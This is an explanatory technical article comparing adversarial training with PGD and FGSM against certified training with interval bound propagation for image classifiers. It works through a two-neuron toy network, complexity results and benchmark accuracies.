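# Training neural networks against attacks or on certified bounds: two approximations of the worst-case loss and what they cost

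## The worst-case loss and the two ways to approximate it

Adversarial robustness is a trained model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. In the standard case, an image classifier may label a photograph correctly, then mislabel it after every pixel has shifted by an amount no human would notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

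Two families of training methods are meant to prevent this. Adversarial training uses an attack to search for damaging inputs and trains the network on the ones it finds. Certified training computes an upper bound on the loss that any allowed change to an input could cause, and trains the network to lower that bound. Both approximate the worst-case loss rather than computing it exactly.

### The robust objective

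A classifier f takes an input x, here a list of numbers such as pixel values, and returns one score per class. These scores are the logits, and the network predicts the class with the highest one. Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters θ (its weights and biases) to lower a loss L(f(x), y), which is small when the true class y has a much higher logit than the others. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an opponent inside that procedure. Their objective, whose form they trace back to the statistician Abraham Wald, is:

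> min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

The change δ has one entry for each input value, and ‖δ‖∞ is the size of its largest entry. The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε therefore lets each input value move up or down by as much as ε, independently of the others. The allowed inputs form a box around x, called the ℓ∞ ball, and ε is the perturbation radius. The inner maximisation gives the highest loss in the box with the network held fixed. E averages that loss over the examples in the data, and the outer minimisation is the training.

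The box roughly approximates the set of pictures that look the same to a person. A picture rotated by a few degrees looks the same but usually lies far outside the box. Mądry and colleagues leave better notions of similarity to later work.

The loss is nearly always cross-entropy, which depends only on differences between logits. For each wrong class i, let the wrong-class margin vᵢ be the logit of class i minus the logit of the true class. A negative margin means the true class is ahead. (Many papers flip the sign.) In the form that Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) use in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, the loss is

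> L = ln(1 + Σ e^vᵢ), with the sum running over the wrong classes.

If L is below ln 2, about 0.693, the sum in this formula is below 1, so every margin is negative and the prediction is correct. A worst-case loss below 0.693 at an example therefore means that no change inside the box can alter the predicted class.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each free to range over [−1, 1], so that the box has its centre at (0, 0) and a radius of 1. The network has two hidden neurons:

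> h1 = ReLU(x1 + a·x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − a·x2), with a = 0.8

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is max(0, z). It leaves a positive number unchanged (the neuron is on) and replaces a negative one with zero (the neuron is off). Because there are two classes, there is only one wrong-class margin, v = h1 + h2 − 2.5. The loss is ln(1 + e^v). At the centre, both neurons give 0, so v is −2.5 and the loss is 0.079.

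We only need to check the corners of the box to find the worst input. Each hidden neuron is a convex function of the inputs, a sum of convex functions is convex, and a convex function on a box reaches its highest value at a corner.

| Corner (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | v | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.474 |
| (1, −1) | 0.2 | 1.8 | −0.5 | 0.474 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | 0.079 |
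| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | 0.079 |

The highest value of h1 + h2 is 2, so the exact worst case is v = −0.5, with a loss of 0.474. That is below 0.693, so the network is robust on the whole box. The two neurons never peak together because when x2 raises one, it lowers the other. While both are on, x2 cancels out of the sum.

### Why the exact maximum is out of reach for real networks

That calculation does not extend to realistic networks. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so its box has 2^3072 corners. Even checking them all would not guarantee finding the worst case, because the margin may not be convex when a neuron has a negative output weight. For example, −ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1) equals −|x1|, which peaks in the middle of the box.

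The general exact method instead works through the on and off states of the ReLUs. Once each ReLU is fixed as on or off, the remaining problem is linear, and standard solvers handle it quickly. But a network with n ReLUs can split into as many as 2^n of these sub-problems, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) observe in *Reluplex*. The networks they studied, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, had 300 ReLUs each, which gives an upper limit of about 10^90 sub-problems. In practice, their solver could leave many neurons unsplit. Only unstable neurons, which are on for some inputs in the box and off for others, create a second case.

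Even a cleverer algorithm almost certainly can't avoid the case-splitting in general. Katz and colleagues argued that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that there is no known efficient general method. Their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. They also showed that the problem remains NP-complete with a single hidden layer and a single output. They traced the difficulty to choosing which neurons are on, and the problem becomes tractable if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. With only identity activations, it reduces to linear programming, a standard result in *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026).

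*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) links the inner maximisation to 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list of n, where each clause can be satisfied in three ways. For each variable, the paper's network computes two values between 0 and 1, one for the variable and one for its negation, and at least one of them is always zero. For each clause, the network adds the three corresponding values and caps the total at 1. Its output is the sum of these capped totals. If the formula has a solution, some input produces an output of n. Otherwise, every input leaves at least one clause at zero, so the output never exceeds n − 1. A program that could maximise any ReLU network over a box could therefore solve 3-SAT.

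Approximating the robust radius is also hard. Li, Xie and Li (2020) report in *SoK* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can be guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius within which a network is truly robust.

These complexity results concern the hardest networks, but training influences which network we get. The results don't rule out training towards networks whose worst case is easy to bound, and certified training relies on this possibility.

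### One bound from below, one from above

Since the true maximum is unavailable, training replaces it with something computable on one side or the other:

> loss at an attacked input ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss from a certifier's bounds

The left inequality holds because an attack, typically projected gradient descent (PGD), returns one point of the box, and the loss at one point cannot exceed the maximum over the box. In the small network, the loss at the unperturbed centre is 0.079, which is a valid but poor lower bound.

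The right inequality relies on a certifier, a method that computes, for each wrong class, a number that the margin provably never exceeds anywhere in the box. Interval bound propagation (IBP) and linear relaxations are the usual certifiers. Training then uses these numbers in the loss formula in place of the actual margins. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, gives two conditions for the result to be a true upper bound. The loss must rise as any wrong-class logit rises, and it must stay the same when one adds a constant to every logit. Cross-entropy meets both conditions.

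The upper bound can be too high for two reasons. First, each margin bound may itself be too high. Second, with more than two classes, different wrong classes may have different worst inputs, but the formula treats a single input as the worst for every wrong class. A bound or loss that can never fall below the true worst case is called sound.

A low loss on attacked inputs shows only that this attack, run with these settings, failed. The true worst-case loss can be any amount higher, and training may have made the search fail without removing every bad input from the box. Mądry and colleagues concede that one can never be certain an attack has found the most damaging example. An upper bound avoids this problem because the true worst-case loss cannot exceed it. Once the bound for an example drops below 0.693, that example is provably robust to every attack within the box, including attacks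 nobody has invented yet. The proof covers only that example and that box, so the certifier has to run again for each new image.

A high upper bound, on the other hand, doesn't show that a network is vulnerable. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a small two-input network whose wrong-class margin never rises above −0.3, so it is robust, while interval bounds allow a margin of up to 0.6. The true worst-case loss is 0.554, but the bound is 1.037, and a loss above 0.693 means a misclassification. Training on such a bound penalises the network for errors it cannot make. This is one reason to expect certified training to reduce accuracy on unchanged inputs, and De Palma reports that networks trained purely on such bounds do perform relatively poorly on them.

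### How researchers score a network

A complete certifier, given enough time, either proves that no allowed change alters the prediction or establishes that one does. An incomplete certifier is faster but may fail to prove robustness that exists. Most modern complete certifiers use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, usually by unstable neuron, and runs a fast incomplete method on each. α,β-CROWN, the winner of this year's verification contest, works this way, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Every problem in the contest has a time limit, so even a complete certifier can leave a case undecided.

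Three percentages summarise a trained network, all measured on test inputs:

- Natural accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when the inputs are unchanged.
- Adversarial accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the attacks tried.
- Certified accuracy is the share for which a sound certifier proves the classification correct under every allowed change.

The true robust accuracy, which usually can't be computed, lies between certified accuracy and adversarial accuracy. A stronger attack can only lower adversarial accuracy and a better certifier can only raise certified accuracy, so the gap between them reflects the limits of the attack and certifier as much as it reflects the network. The proofs behind certified accuracy also have a small limitation. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, whereas actual networks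 use rounded floating-point numbers, so results can differ in cases very close to the decision boundary.

Most results in this field come from three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and TinyImageNet (somewhat larger photographs in 200 classes). With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual radii are 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST, 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and 1/255 for TinyImageNet. Ordinary image files store 256 brightness levels, so a radius of 2/255 lets each colour value change by up to two levels.

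The usual network is CNN7, which has seven convolutional and linear layers and over ten million parameters. Trained normally, it reaches natural accuracies of 99.50%, 91.27% and 47.96% on the three collections, according to *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark that re-tuned the main training methods under common conditions. But published scores tend to be too high. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) found that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images. When Kaulen et al. tuned on separate images, every method they re-ran on CIFAR-10 did worse.

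### Resistance to attacks, or proof

In the CTBENCH results for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the PGD-trained network has a natural accuracy of 88.67% and an adversarial accuracy of 72.41%. Its certified accuracy is listed as roughly zero, which here means that the verifier could not certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. The network may well be robust on most of the images that survived the attacks, but this has not been proven. The network with the highest certified accuracy, 64.41%, was trained on a loss that mixes an attack with interval bounds. Its natural accuracy is 78.82%, about ten points lower than the PGD-trained network's, and its adversarial accuracy is 67.69%, about five points lower.

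Whether that is a good trade depends on who might supply the inputs and how much harm a mistake would do. Mądry and colleagues defend attack-based training by comparing it to cryptography, where security is also judged against opponents with limited computing power. On this view, if gradient-based search is the best attack available, a network that withstands it is safe enough in practice. Li and colleagues give a reason for doubt: many defences that had withstood known attacks later failed against attackers who adapted to them. For a service that sorts holiday photographs, the first argument is probably sufficient, and ten points of accuracy would be a lot to give up. The argument is much harder to accept for the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues examined, which must never report "clear of conflict" while an intruder is close and on a collision course. Even a long record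 of failed attacks would not rule out an input that causes this error, so a proof is needed.

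## Training on attacks: the procedure and what it leaves unproved

Adversarial training has to rerun the attack every time an image comes up, because the weights have been updated since and the most damaging change to the image is probably different. Mądry and colleagues set out the version that most later work builds on, which uses PGD as the attack.

### The procedure

For each training image x with true class y, the steps are:

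1. Pick a random starting point in the box around x.
2. Holding the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input values. For each value, its sign tells whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every input value by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Move any value that has left the box back to the nearest edge. This is the projection.
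5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. At the final point, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and update the weights as in ordinary training.

Steps 2 to 4 fit in one line:

> next point = clip( current point + α · sign(∇ₓ L) )

Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, which adds a second limit. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that for the ℓ∞ box, applying the two limits in either order gives the nearest allowed point. This isn't true in general for an ℓ2 ball.

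For MNIST at radius 0.3, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8 brightness levels out of 255, they used seven steps of 2 levels. They kept only the sign of the gradient because the step size is easier to choose when every value moves by exactly α, however steep the loss is. Moving a value from one edge of the box to the other takes a distance of 2ε, which is 0.6 on MNIST and 16 levels on CIFAR-10. The steps add up to 0.4 and 14 levels, enough to reach any edge from the centre but not always enough to cross the whole box. Much smaller steps would often leave the attack short of a peak in the loss, while much larger ones would make it jump back and forth over the peaks. More steps allow a finer search, but each one requires a forward and backward pass through the network.

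A restart runs the whole attack again from a new random point and keeps the most damaging result. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit from restarts in training, since each image gets a new starting point in the next pass through the data. Restarts matter more in testing, where a missed error makes the network look more robust than it is. Their MNIST network correctly classified 93.2% of images attacked with 40 steps from a single start. Accuracy fell to 91.8% with 100 steps from a single start, 90.4% with 20 starts of 40 steps, and 89.3% with 20 starts of 100 steps, so the weakest attack overstated the network's robustness by almost four points.

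To get an idea of how much more a longer search would find, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the box, but their final losses were very similar. The researchers conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will find inputs with much higher loss. The experiment is decent evidence about the peaks that gradients lead to, but little evidence about any isolated peak that a gradient search would miss.

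### A search that gets stuck

The two-neuron network from the previous section shows how a gradient search can miss the worst case. Its margin is v = h1 + h2 − 2.5, where h1 = ReLU(x1 + 0.8·x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − 0.8·x2), and the highest margin in the box is −0.5.

Suppose PGD starts at (0.5, 0.2) with a step size of 0.25. Both neurons are on because x1 > |x2|. Raising x1 raises both of them, while the effects of x2 cancel, so only x1 moves. It goes from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 1, the edge of the box. The margin rises from −1.5 to −1 to −0.5, so the attack finds the true worst case in two steps.

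If the attack starts at (−0.5, 0), both neurons receive −0.5 and are off. A tiny change to either input leaves them off, so the gradient is zero and the attack doesn't move, however many steps it runs. It returns v = −2.5 and a loss of 0.079, but the true worst-case loss is 0.474.

The attack gets stuck like this whenever it starts where x1 is below −0.8·|x2|, which is 30% of the box. Every other start leads to the true worst case if the attack has enough steps. One random start fails three times in ten, but ten independent starts all fail only about six times in a million. Restarts solve the problem here because good starting points are common, but they may not be common in a box with 3,072 dimensions. If only one start in a million led to the worst input, ten independent starts would find it about one time in 100,000.

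The stuck attack leads to the right conclusion about this network, which is robust, but to the wrong one if the constant is changed from 2.5 to 1.5. The true worst margin is then 0.5, with a loss of 0.974, so the network misclassifies inputs along the whole edge where x1 = 1. Starting from (−0.5, 0), the attack still doesn't move. It returns a margin of −1.5 and a loss of 0.201, far below the 0.693 that marks a possible error, so anyone relying on it would wrongly conclude that the network is robust.

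The stuck point also weakens training. Both neurons are off there, so their incoming weights get no gradient. Only the constant gets one, and it is less than a third as large as at the true worst input (0.18 against 0.62).

### Danskin's theorem and its conditions

Step 6 treats the attacked image as fixed data, but the worst input depends on the weights and may change when they do. So it isn't obvious that lowering the loss at the old worst input also lowers the worst-case loss.

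The usual justification is a theorem John Danskin published in 1967. Suppose the loss changes smoothly with the weights, and exactly one point in the box gives the highest loss. Then the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at that point, so one can find the worst input, hold it fixed, and differentiate as usual.

ReLU networks don't meet the smoothness condition, because the loss has a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks take up no volume, so training should practically never land on one, which seems reasonable.

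A more serious difficulty is that the theorem needs the actual maximum, which PGD may not find. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, say that the theorem therefore does not strictly apply, but that adversarial training seems to work in practice against the kind of change used in training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* gives a minimal example of the failure. A single ReLU neuron with weight θ = 1 receives an input x′ between −1 and 1, and the loss is the square of its output. The worst input is x′ = 1, but at x′ = 0 the gradients with respect to the input and θ are both zero. If an attack stops there, training cannot change θ, and the worst-case loss stays as high as it was at the start.

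Mądry and colleagues answer that any local peak PGD finds is the highest point of some smaller region, so the theorem applies to that region and the update makes progress against an attacker confined to it. This is true, but the real attacker can choose any point in the box.

Even if an attack finds a worst-case input, training on it can raise the worst-case loss when other inputs tie with it. Mądry and colleagues state as a corollary that the gradient at any one of the tied inputs gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which a step in that direction raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate.

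The same effect can occur in the two-neuron network with its constant back at 2.5. Give the two neurons separate weights on x2, a1 and a2, both starting at 0.8, and let training change only these. The corners (1, 1) and (1, −1) tie for the worst, at v = −0.5. Suppose the attack returns (1, 1). Near the current weights, the margin there is a1 − a2 − 0.5, so the update lowers a1 and raises a2, say to 0.7 and 0.9. The margin at (1, 1) drops to −0.7, but the margin at (1, −1), which is a2 − a1 − 0.5, rises to −0.3. The worst-case loss therefore rises from 0.474 to 0.554, even though the attack found a true maximum. A smaller learning rate would reduce the increase but not eliminate it.

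*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) traces the flaw to relying on a single adversarial example, because making a network less sensitive to one can make it more sensitive to others near the same input. It is less clear how often this does harm in practice. If training can also change the constant and the other weights in the two-neuron network, a small enough step lowers the loss at both corners, because the changes that help at both outweigh the two that conflict. A large network has many more weights where the same change can lower the loss at tied inputs together.

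The experimental results are mixed too. Latorre and colleagues designed an update direction based on what they regard as the correct reading of Danskin's theorem. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* reports that, on CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster with this direction than with PGD early in training, for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a common layer that rescales values between other layers). For ReLU networks with batch normalisation, which most people in this field use, plain PGD training still did better, and current theory can't explain why.

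Proofs that adversarial training works exist for much simpler cases. *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora) bounds the number of training iterations for two-layer networks, assuming that a linear boundary can separate the classes and using a modified loss for the attack. But *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that alternating between the best attack and the best response to it may never converge, even for a linear classifier in a simple statistical model where a robust solution exists.

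For deep networks, the case for step 6 is mostly empirical. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked training images fall steadily in their runs, and took this as a sign that they were solving the original problem. But this loss is measured only on the inputs that the attack found, so with a weak enough attack it can fall while the network stays vulnerable.

### Single-step training and its collapse

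The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the gradient attack that needs the least computation. It starts from the unchanged image and takes one step of size ε, which moves every input value with a nonzero gradient to an edge of the box. If the loss were linear across the box, the result would be the exact worst case. Mądry and colleagues note that at small radii the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to be reasonable to train against.

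At a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 it wasn't. These are the accuracies of their larger network after three kinds of training:

| Training | Unchanged images | FGSM attack | PGD attack, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples (7 steps) | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network classifies almost all FGSM-attacked images correctly, but no PGD-attacked ones. It even does better on FGSM-attacked images than on unchanged ones, which is suspicious because an attack should make classification harder. Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces a very restricted set of changes, and the network overfits to them.

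Later work calls this failure catastrophic overfitting. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) credit Wong and colleagues (2020) with identifying it. They describe accuracy against PGD dropping rapidly to about zero while accuracy against the single-step attack stays high. The collapse doesn't show in the training loss, because that loss is computed on the attack the network has learned to defeat. Someone training this way needs to run a multi-step attack on held-out images regularly, and go back to an earlier copy of the weights if accuracy against it collapses.

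Small changes to FGSM can delay the collapse with little extra computation. Wong and colleagues started FGSM from a random point in the box and lengthened the step to 1.25ε, which prevents the collapse at moderate radii. A later variant, N-FGSM, draws the starting point from a box twice as wide, takes a step of ε and omits the projection. According to De Palma and colleagues, it keeps some robustness to PGD at larger radii with no extra computation. Without the projection, the final point can be up to 3ε from the image, so the loss there is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the worst-case loss within ε.

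At still larger radii, noise isn't enough, and researchers add a penalty that keeps the loss close to linear around each image. This penalty suits FGSM, whose single step relies on the gradient at the starting point still being accurate at the end of the step. Training can make the attack fail by curving the loss between those two points.

### Missed errors and broken defences

Multi-step attacks are much more reliable, but they can miss errors too. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) ran PGD on an image of a handwritten eight for 200 steps with 10 random restarts, at a radius of 0.1. The small convolutional network they tested still classified the worst image PGD found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same radius that makes the network classify the image as a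 two.

We can't judge from one image how common such misses are, but networks that an exact solver can handle give a rough limit. On an MNIST network that Gowal and colleagues trained with interval bounds, the same attack produced an error rate of 2.11% at radius 0.1, while the solver proved that the rate could be no higher than 2.23%. The attack therefore missed errors on at most 12 of the 10,000 test images. For their CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255, the two rates are 45.09% and 49.98%, so the attack missed at most 489 errors, although the solver may have run out of time on many of those images. The training of these networks made them easy to verify and probably also easier to attack thoroughly, so the limits may not carry over to networks trained only on attacks.

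False claims of robustness have usually come from testing against too weak an attack. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that reports 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7 but tested only with FGSM. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could really be 70% accurate at that radius.

In the CTBENCH paper, Mao and colleagues cite Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020) on defences that failed against attackers who adapted to them. Athalye and his co-authors state the main problem in their title, *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security*. A defence can make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the damaging inputs, much as a search that starts on the flat part of the two-neuron network misses the worst case. An attacker who knows this can start elsewhere,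 use a different loss, or search without gradients.

PGD training has a much better record. Croce and Hein (2020) built AutoAttack, a suite of several attacks that need no manual tuning, and Mao and colleagues report that PGD-trained networks stayed robust against strong attacks of this kind. Using a variety of attacks matters because, as *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* reports, different attacks find differently shaped changes, and combining several can lower measured accuracy further than any one of them alone. Stronger attacks do lower the accuracy of PGD-trained networks by a few points, as the restarts did on MNIST, but not to zero, as happens with FGSM-trained networks.

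There is also some direct evidence that these networks have learned something useful. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their MNIST network used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Each of the three scales a pixel, subtracts a threshold and applies a ReLU. A pixel that starts far enough below the threshold can't affect the output, whatever an attacker does to it within the radius. The thresholds also create regions with no gradient, which may partly explain why extra restarts found more errors on MNIST. The filters alone weren't enough. When Mądry and colleagues built these features in by hand without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled the network on every test image.

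### Why these networks resist proof

Running a complete verifier on a network after training it on attacks may not give a useful guarantee. Gowal and colleagues tried this with a PGD-trained MNIST network whose error rate under attack at radius 0.1 was only 1.34%. They gave an exact solver ten minutes per image and used a simpler relaxation if time ran out, but could not prove an upper bound on the worst-case error rate below the trivial 100%.

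Both neurons in the two-neuron network are unstable, so a complete verifier has at most four cases to solve. The highest margin is −0.5 with both neurons on, −0.9 with either neuron on alone, and −2.5 with both off. The largest of these, −0.5, is the exact worst case, and it does not depend on a starting point. The method becomes difficult with more unstable neurons, because each one can double the number of cases.

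Branch and bound can avoid most of this work because the verifier closes a whole group of cases, without splitting it further, as soon as the group's bound shows that every margin is negative. With many unstable neurons, the bounds tend to be loose, so the verifier closes few groups early and the number of open cases grows until time runs out.

Mao and colleagues measured how much the training method affects the number of unstable neurons. For each image, they sampled 50 random changes within the radius and counted the neurons that switched on or off between samples. On MNIST at radius 0.1, a network trained with IBP had about a third as many unstable neurons as one trained with EDAC, an adversarial training method that generally produced networks at least as robust as PGD training did in their tests. Fifty samples can miss a neuron that rarely switches, so the counts are lower limits. For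 the certified networks, the counts were very close to the upper limits given by interval bounds. They report no such check for the EDAC network, so the true difference could be larger.

The maximum number of cases grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons, so going from 300 unstable neurons to 100 reduces it from about 10^90 to about 10^30. That is still too many for any computer to check, so a verifier also needs bounds tight enough to settle most cases early.

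Training on attacks helps somewhat with both unstable neurons and loose bounds. Mao and colleagues found far fewer unstable neurons after adversarial training than after ordinary training. De Palma and colleagues found that training with more attack steps lowers the interval-bound loss, which they attribute to the network behaving more linearly around each image. But the adversarial loss contains no term for the bounds, so any tightening is a by-product, and in these experiments it was not enough to make the networks verifiable.

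## Training on certifier bounds: intervals and linear relaxations

Certified training directly lowers a verifier's bounds, which adversarial training tightens only as a by-product. Most current methods go back to two papers from 2018. In one, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter bounded each ReLU with straight lines. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) credits them with the first linear relaxation of a neural network. In the other, Matthew Mirman, Timon Gehr and Martin Vechev borrowed several bounding methods from program analysis, the simplest of which keeps one interval per neuron. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) credits them with being the first to train a certifiably robust network with intervals. Gowal and colleagues then changed the loss, the last layer and the training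 schedule, and interval training began to beat more elaborate methods on most standard tests.

### Interval bound propagation

IBP passes a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron through the network, one layer at a time. At the input, these are the edges of the box, x − ε and x + ε. At a linear layer (fully connected or convolutional) with weights W and biases b, it is easier to work with the centre μ and the radius r of each interval:

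> μ = (u + l)/2, r = (u − l)/2
>
> μ′ = Wμ + b, r′ = |W|r
>
> l′ = μ′ − r′, u′ = μ′ + r′

Here |W| is W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. The centre goes through the layer like an ordinary input. The output radius is how far the output rises above its centre when every input is at the end of its interval that raises the output most. A weight of −3 on an input with radius 0.1 therefore adds 0.3 to the output radius, just as a weight of +3 would. This form takes two matrix multiplications, while working directly from l and u takes four.

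For an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, sigmoid or tanh, IBP applies the function to both ends:

> l′ = σ(l), u′ = σ(u)

For a single neuron in the first layer, the interval is exact. Errors enter later because IBP lets each neuron in a layer take any value in its interval regardless of the others. The values a layer can jointly reach usually form a smaller, tilted shape, which IBP replaces with the upright box around it. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Morawiecki, Śmieja et al., 2019) illustrates this "wrapping effect" with a square that each layer rotates by 45 degrees. After one rotation, the upright box is √2 times as wide as the original square. After two, the square has its original outline again, but the box is twice as wide. After eight, which make a full turn, the box is 16 times as wide.

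On the two-neuron network from the first section, the calculation is short. The input box has centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1).

> x1 + 0.8·x2: centre 0, radius 1 + 0.8 = 1.8
>
> x1 − 0.8·x2: centre 0, radius 1 + |−0.8| = 1.8
>
> After ReLU: h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1.8
>
> h1 + h2 ≤ 3.6, so v ≤ 3.6 − 2.5 = 1.1

The resulting loss is 1.387, almost three times the true worst-case loss of 0.474. Because the IBP loss is above 0.693, IBP can't prove that the network is robust, even though it is.

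The radius formula loses the correlation between the two neurons. h1 reaches 1.8 only where x2 = 1, and h2 reaches 1.8 only where x2 = −1, because x2 raises h1 and lowers h2. The formula takes absolute values, which turns both 0.8 and −0.8 into 0.8 and discards this difference in sign.

### From bounds to a loss

Bounding each logit separately and then subtracting would lose another correlation at the last layer. Suppose the logit of a wrong class is 3h and the logit of the true class is 2h, with h between 0 and 1. The first is at most 3 and the second is at least 0, so the separate bounds show only that the margin is at most 3. Subtracting first gives a margin of 3h − 2h = h, which is at most 1.

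Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the last linear layer with the margin. They subtract the true class's row of weights from each wrong class's row, then apply the interval rule to the result. The formula for v in the small network is already in this form. On MNIST at radius 0.4, merging cut the share of test images that IBP failed to certify from 30.09% to 26.21% for their smallest network. For their largest network, trained with a better loss, merging made almost no difference (16.39% against 16.33%).

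The bounds then go into a set of worst-case logits, in which the true class has its lowest possible logit and every wrong class its highest. With the last layer merged, this amounts to giving the true class 0 and each wrong class i its margin bound v̄ᵢ. Cross-entropy then has the same form as in the first section, with the bounds in place of the actual margins:

> L_spec = ln(1 + Σ e^v̄ᵢ)

Mirman and his co-authors had instead applied a softplus, a smoothed ReLU, to each margin separately. In tests by Gowal and colleagues, cross-entropy alone reduced the uncertified share from 30.09% to 25.67% for the smallest network, and from 18.32% to 16.39% for the largest.

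The full training loss also includes L_fit, the ordinary loss on the unchanged image:

> L = κ·L_fit + (1 − κ)·L_spec

When κ is above zero, this mixture can fall below the true worst-case loss, so it isn't sound. This doesn't affect the certificates, because the certifier runs separately on the finished network.

The final value of κ sets a tradeoff between natural and certified accuracy. In IBP runs by Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, lowering κ to 0 by the end of the schedule gave a natural accuracy of 41.57% and a certified accuracy of 29.19%. Stopping at 0.5 gave 50.99% and 27.32%. Stopping at 0.5 seems better unless only certified accuracy matters, since it adds about nine points of natural accuracy and loses about two points of certified accuracy.

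### How a weight update uses the bound

Calculating the bound takes only additions, multiplications, absolute values and ReLUs. Each of these has a gradient everywhere except at isolated kinks, so standard software can backpropagate through the calculation. Certified training therefore differentiates the bound directly as an explicit function of the weights. It doesn't need Danskin's theorem, because there is no inner search whose answer has to be held fixed.

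Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, write the gradient out for a network with one hidden layer. Before its ReLU, a hidden neuron with weights w has the upper bound

> w·x + ε·‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The gradient of this bound with respect to w is x + ε·sign(w), and for the lower bound it is x − ε·sign(w). Ordinary training would compute the same gradient if the neuron's input were x + ε·sign(w), the corner of the box that raises this neuron most. In adversarial training, all neurons receive the same attacked image. In IBP training, each neuron effectively has its own corner, and as Wang and colleagues point out, the resulting bound generally doesn't correspond to any single input.

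In the small network, the corner for the first neuron is (1, 1) and the corner for the second is (1, −1). At a margin bound of 1.1, the gradient of the loss with respect to that bound is 0.75. The gradients for the two pairs of incoming weights are therefore 0.75·(1, 1) and 0.75·(1, −1). With a learning rate of 0.1, and everything else held fixed, the weights change as follows:

> (1, 0.8) → (0.925, 0.725)
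>
> (1, −0.8) → (0.925, −0.725)

Each neuron's upper bound falls from 1.8 to 1.65, the margin bound falls from 1.1 to 0.8, and the loss falls from 1.387 to 1.171. The true worst margin also falls, from −0.5 to −0.65. Half of the improvement in the margin bound comes from the smaller weights on x2. These don't affect the true worst case, because x2 cancels there, so this part of the update only tightens the bound.

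The IBP update shrinks both x2 weights, whereas the PGD update in the previous section, computed at the corner (1, 1), shrank one and enlarged the other, which raised the worst-case loss.

### Why training needs a schedule

Starting IBP training at the full radius tends to fail. Gowal and colleagues tried it on MNIST at radius 0.4, and none of the networks exceeded 11.35% accuracy, which is what a network would get by labeling every test image "1".

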